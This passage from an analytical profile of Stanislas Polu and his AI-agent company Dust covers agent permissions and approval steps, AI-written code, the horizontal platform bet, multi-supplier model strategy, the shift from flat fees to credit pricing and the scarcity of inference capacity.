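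By 2026 he expected the relationship to "flip" on long tasks, with the agent organising the work and several people steering it. This gives the agent much more control than he envisaged in 2024, so the remaining safeguards matter more. Administrators can mark an action, such as sending an email, as high-stakes, and the agent then needs a user's confirmation. Polu says Dust can build a decent approval step into Slack but not into GitHub, where an agent can only post text.

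He also has a rule that agents and people should have the same powers in the product, so if people can create, edit and start the tasks in a pod, agents must be able to as well. The rule stops Dust from designing for only one kind of user. Polu also hopes it will gradually make it harder to tell whether a person or an agent did a piece of work, which he finds exciting. But someone tracing a wrong figure in a presentation will probably want to know which of them produced it. Without exceptions, the rule would also let an agent approve its own emails.

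Agents can have the same features as employees without having the same permissions, and Dust's public descriptions of those permissions conflict. Anthropic writes that Dust limits each agent to the data and tools its user is cleared for. According to Scaleway's summary of her talk, Pham said Dust deliberately separates an agent's permissions from its user's, so that an agent can see data or take actions that the employee using it can't. The product may have changed between the two accounts, or customers may be able to choose either arrangement. A company would need to know which applies, because an agent with wider access than its user could reveal confidential information to that user.

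Programmers have handed the most work to AI. According to figures Anthropic published, AI wrote roughly 30% of Dust's code in early 2025 and now writes between 60% and 90%, depending on the engineer. Polu told French Tech Journal that his engineers now "supervise, review and coach the models". He says the engineers talk to one another more because they spend more of their time deciding what to build.

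He accepts that this is a problem for junior staff, who used to learn on the simple tasks that agents now do. He says speed and dependability now matter less, while judgment and a sense of ownership matter more. He also thinks AI lets beginners do far more, and describes a high-school student who built a whole game during an internship at Dust. When the staff asked to see the code, the student replied, "The what?" He couldn't have reviewed the game's code, and reviewing code is now a large part of an engineer's job at Dust. Polu doesn't say how a beginner would learn to do it.

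## How does he think a company can earn money from models it does not own?

Dust buys its models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other laboratories, so it must offer customers something they can't get from those suppliers directly. When Polu left OpenAI, he thought the models were already good enough to be useful, and he has bet on the product since. As part of that product, Dust maintains the connections between agents and company data. He told Latent Space that this is "boring infrastructure work" but valuable, like Stripe's work maintaining the connections that payments run through.

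Hubert told Sequoia Capital that Dust's slogan was "No GPUs before PMF". GPUs are the chips that train and run models, and PMF is product-market fit, the point at which customers clearly want the product. He thought training a frontier model was very expensive and very risky, and Dust wouldn't know what to train it for until it had seen what customers did. His technical reason was that a model's training data ends on some date, so it can't cover what happened inside a company last week. Fine-tuning, or further training on a company's own documents, was a popular remedy at the time. Hubert seems to credit Polu (the transcript has "Dan") with the objection that fine-tuning is expensive, has to be repeated regularly and is wrong for most of what companies wanted from it.

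The slogan doesn't rule out using GPUs later. In November 2024 Polu said that a company like his might eventually have to "own the model", because in AI products the model is so close to what the user sees. He meant training an existing model further, since building one from scratch "would be crazy". He had no strong opinion on whether this would be necessary.

Dust also lets anyone copy its code. Polu isn't worried about this, because he thinks the value lies in the people who will keep developing it.

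### One product for the whole company

Dust is a horizontal platform, meaning that it serves every team in a company, while a vertical product serves one job, such as legal work. Polu's main evidence for choosing a horizontal platform is how many employees use it. He told Latent Space that 60% to 70% of all staff at an average enterprise customer used Dust every week, and that 88% used it every day at the customer with the highest usage.

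He told Sequoia Capital that a customer first picks a couple of tasks to try Dust on. Use grows slowly for a while, then jumps to about 70% of the company. By then the original tasks are a minor part of what people do with Dust. One customer with a few hundred employees had a few hundred agents.

These are Dust's own figures, and a weekly user may be someone who asked only one question that week. More recent totals suggest that such customers are unusual. MLOps Community reports that Dust has 51,000 users in more than 3,000 companies, or about 17 per company. Polu had said his target customers were technology firms with 500 to 5,000 staff. If 60% of the staff at a 500-person firm used Dust, 170 such firms would account for all 51,000 users. Most of the 3,000 companies must therefore be small or have only a few people using the product.

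Dust is also hard to sell because it is horizontal. A vertical company can offer to solve lawyers' problems, but a buyer who hears that Dust can do almost anything asks, "yes, but for what?" Polu still called this painful in June 2026. He would love to tell people what Dust is best at, but he thinks Dust would lose its claim to equip the whole company if he did.

Swyx, one of the Latent Space hosts, argued for first building one product for one niche, earning a reputation there, and later turning the underlying technology into a platform. His examples were Perplexity, which started with search, and Amazon, which started as a shop and now also sells cloud computing. Polu doubted that a company like Zendesk, known for customer-support software, could expand to other departments so easily. He accepted that niche products can be very powerful in sales and support, where companies work in similar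 ways. Dust is betting on all the other work, which differs from company to company.

Early in 2024, Polu told Madrona that Dust often beat vertical products, and gave sales and support as likely examples. Dust's customers could write their own instructions and combine information from several sources, such as Slack and Notion. He warned that this advantage might shrink once customers wanted the software to complete actions, such as emailing a prospect, because vertical products would be more deeply integrated. By June 2026 he thought specialised platforms were the best place for first-line customer support.

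Vertical companies have done well since. According to The Information's *SpaceX Nears $60B Cursor Acquisition, Meta's Open Source Model Family* (2026), SpaceX was close to paying $60 billion in August for Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. But agents are most advanced in programming, so the price may reflect that more than any general advantage of vertical products. Vertical companies also face competition from the laboratories. The Information's *Elon Musk Addresses Cursor Staff, Nebius' Nvidia Groq Chip Adoption* (2026) appeared under a headline about Rogo and Hebbia, which specialize in AI for finance. Their revenue was rising, but a Claude product for finance threatened them.

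Investors have continued to back Dust on a much smaller scale. It had raised $20 million by September 2024, according to the podcast episode *One AI Agent to Rule Them All?* (2024). French Tech Journal reports that it raised another $40 million in May 2026, in a round led by the investment firm Abstract. Sequoia invested again, as did the venture arms of Snowflake, which stores company data, and Datadog, whose monitoring software Dust uses. Dust reported more than 300,000 agents and named Doctolib, Persona and Clay among its customers. These figures don't show whether it makes a profit.

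### Suppliers that are also competitors

Polu expected from the start that several laboratories would compete, and that customers would pay for an easy way to switch between them. By late 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered the best model at times. Dust changes its default model when a new one looks good, and customers with stronger opinions can choose their own.

He calls this freedom the first step towards a company's "sovereignty". At VivaTech he compared depending on one laboratory to owning appliances that run only on one supplier's electricity. "You want to buy your machines separately from your energy," he said.

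Models differ in what they do well, so a customer who changes models can't assume that an agent will still work. In 2024, for example, Polu suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was better at using tools than the newer GPT-4o. These differences also give customers a reason to want a choice of models. If all models became equally good, customers would care mainly about price, and Polu told Sequoia Capital that they would then no longer need anything to route work between models.

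In June 2026 Brinkmann asked him why a customer wouldn't simply use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Polu gave MLOps Community three reasons:

- Cowork runs on one person's computer, which makes it hard for several people to work with it on a shared task.
- Dust gives administrators more control over who can use which tools, skills and data. He called Cowork "a little bit more" of a Wild West in this respect.
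- A customer of Dust isn't stuck with one laboratory's models.

The first reason soon became weaker. In September, OpenAI announced "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computers and permanent access to the user's accounts, as Lellouche reported in *OpenAI dévoile « dots », ses assistants mignons pour démocratiser l'IA agentique* (2026). Anthropic followed in October with Claude Duet, which Lellouche's *Anthropic dévoile Claude Duet, un agent IA qui travaille pour vous* (2026) describes as an assistant that watches the user's applications, sends a summary every morning and carries out tasks on a virtual machine in the cloud. Both are personal assistants, so they don't replace Dust's shared workspaces. But Polu had said that collaboration required moving agents off the user's computer, and his two best-known suppliers have now done that.

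The laboratories can also improve their administrative controls, and Polu said he was describing Cowork only "as of today". His third reason should last longer, because Anthropic would have to sell OpenAI's models to match it, but it doesn't protect Dust from other companies that resell several models.

A choice of suppliers also helps when one of them runs short of capacity. In June 2026 Google limited Meta's access to its Gemini models for this reason, according to a summary of the technology talk show TBPN's *Open-Source AI Battle, Google Throttles Meta, Micron Margins Moon* (2026). Dust, a much smaller company, could face the same limit.

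Polu ended the interview by mentioning "two black holes" in the market, presumably OpenAI and Anthropic. He doubts they will take the whole market, because he expects people to work completely differently in ten years even if models stop improving. That is a good reason to expect many new products, but the laboratories could sell them too.

### From a flat fee to credits

Dust originally charged a flat fee, which Polu compared to a Chinese buffet, where people pay once and take as much as they like. He wanted customers to use Dust freely and discover what it was good for, and he assumed costs would eventually fall. At the end of 2025 the models improved sharply, and agents began doing much more work. By June 2026 he considered the flat fee unsustainable, and Dust was moving to credit-based pricing, which charges customers according to how much they use the models.

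Some invented numbers show why. Suppose Dust charges $30 a month per person. The models cost it $4 a month for a light user and $90 for a heavy one. With credits, it charges customers the cost of the models plus 25%. For a team of ten, before salaries and other expenses, the monthly result is:

| Heavy users in the team | Cost of models | Result with a flat fee | Result with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
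| 1 | $126 | $174 profit | $31.50 profit |
| 3 | $298 | $2 profit | $74.50 profit |
| 4 | $384 | $84 loss | $96 profit |

With a flat fee, light users cover the cost of heavy ones, and one more heavy user can turn a small profit into a loss. Credits remove that risk, but also the large profit on customers who hardly use the product.

Polu's main argument for credits is that Dust doesn't control what it pays for models. FrenchWeb's *Derrière les Dots, OPEN AI recadre ses prix* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI revised its prices around the time it presented dots. If a laboratory releases an excellent but very expensive model, a company that charges a flat fee "just can't serve it". With credits, Dust can offer the model and let customers decide whether it is worth the money.

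The horizontal bet depends on employees trying things that nobody planned, and they will probably try fewer of them when each attempt uses up credits.

Credits also don't tie the price to what the work is worth. Hubert told Sequoia Capital about a customer expanding into a new country that was saving more than 600 hours a month by using agents to check companies' websites against incorporation documents in a foreign language. "I'm thinking our pricing is terrible," he said. If those checks used few tokens, credits would also bring in little money.

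### Why tokens may stay expensive

Polu still expects tokens to become very cheap eventually. He thinks that once models stop improving, competition will push the price down towards the cost of electricity, much as it made mobile phone service cheap. He used to think this would happen soon after a plateau, but in June 2026 he told MLOps Community that he had recently changed his mind. Demand had grown so much, he said, that inference capacity was scarce, and companies that had bought it in advance could keep high margins even if models stopped improving.

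He came close to this idea in 2024, when he told Sequoia Capital that if the best model were open, meaning anyone could download it, it would probably be too large for most companies to run. Hubert added that they might still pay someone else to run it. Polu also predicted then that excitement about AI would fall and that the industry was entering "a pretty tough period", but less than two years later he attributed high prices to too much demand.

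The shortage seems real. Google's limits on Meta fit Polu's account, and TBPN also reports that demand from AI has sent profits soaring at Micron, which makes memory chips. The same episode covers GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that was closing the gap with the best closed ones. Polu's old view implies that a good free model should make tokens cheap fairly quickly, but his new view implies that it won't, because somebody still has to find the chips to run it.

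It is less clear who keeps the money. A laboratory that owns or has reserved enough chips can profit from a shortage, but one that needs more must pay the higher price. Micron's results suggest that chip makers are taking part of the gain. Polu gave no figures for the laboratories' margins.

He adds to the demand himself, because he wants the best model available for most of what he does with agents. He gives two replies to the objection that nobody needs a model with the abilities of a PhD to fill in customer records in Salesforce. The light-hearted one is that nobody needs a fast MacBook for spreadsheets either, but everybody wants one. The serious one is that a better model might add "one nine" of reliability, for example by raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

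Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability means one mistake in 1,000 records instead of ten. Nobody knows in advance which records are wrong, so a person has to check them all, which takes almost 17 hours at a minute each. That is 100 minutes of work for each mistake found at 99% reliability, and 1,000 minutes at 99.9%. A company can sensibly stop checking once a mistake costs less to fix later than to find by checking. Polu describes the same progression, from checking every result to checking once a week to never looking again.

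The argument is sound if the expensive model adds a nine, but he offers no measurements. It also depends on the task, because one wrong bank account number may cost far more than 1,000 minutes. Brinkmann mentioned a joke about people who pay 90 cents for an agent to do what Zapier, an ordinary automation service, does for five cents.

### Companies that build their own software

Polu thinks agents threaten companies that sell subscriptions to business software. In 2024 he and the Latent Space hosts discussed a company, almost certainly the payments firm Klarna, that was replacing Salesforce and Zendesk with its own AI system. He reasoned that if an agent enters and retrieves the information, employees no longer need the software's screens and menus, and the company is left paying "a hundred times the price" for a database.

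He expected only technology companies whose growth had slowed to replace the software they buy with their own, because they had both the engineers and a reason to cut costs. He thought a fast-growing company should buy software to save time, and Dust itself paid Temporal, a supplier of workflow software, prices he called "crazy expensive". He also thought companies outside technology couldn't build a replacement.

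By June 2026 his example was a small biscuit maker in the German countryside. It pays 20,000 or 30,000 a year (he didn't give the currency) for a system that manages orders and supplies, and uses three of its 10,000 features. He now thinks an agent could build those three, though in 2024 he had put companies like this one among those that couldn't replace their software.

The new program would run with a small database in a sandbox, an isolated computer in the cloud. Agents would work with the data directly, and each employee could have a different view of it. The sandbox would shut down when nobody needed it and restart in about a tenth of a second. If an agent broke something, the company could restore an earlier copy. Polu sees this as the next step after the spreadsheet, and expects one person in a hundred to build such programs and the rest to use them. He thinks the design would fail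 if hundreds of agents were changing the program at once, though a company such as a biscuit maker is a long way from that.

Dust hadn't built all of this yet. Its users could create small applications, but these showed a snapshot of the data until an agent fetched new figures. Polu also admitted that existing no-code tools could do much of the job, and that he found it hard to explain "why they didn't conquer the world". One possible reason is that somebody has to maintain the software. When a tax rule changes, the biscuit maker's current supplier updates its software for every customer. If the company used its own program instead, it would have to notice the change and get an agent to handle it correctly.

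Polu's argument also applies to Dust. If a small company can replace its order system, a larger one can copy Dust's public code and have agents adapt it. He answers that the value lies in the people who keep improving the product. That is also the best argument for the software companies he expects to suffer.

### The billion-dollar company with one employee

In 2023 Polu predicted the first billion-dollar company run by a single person, and suggested that somebody might already have started it. He joked that Altman later stole the line from him. In November 2024 he conceded to Latent Space that such a company would grow so fast that people should have seen it by then. He thought it hadn't appeared because products like Dust didn't exist yet, although he was already selling Dust.

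He had "a bit more" faith in a billion-dollar company with 20 engineers, which could avoid most of the burden of management. That forecast is much safer, because it had already come true. Instagram had 13 employees and used no AI agents when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had about ten employees and no product to sell in September 2024, when investors reportedly valued it at $5 billion.
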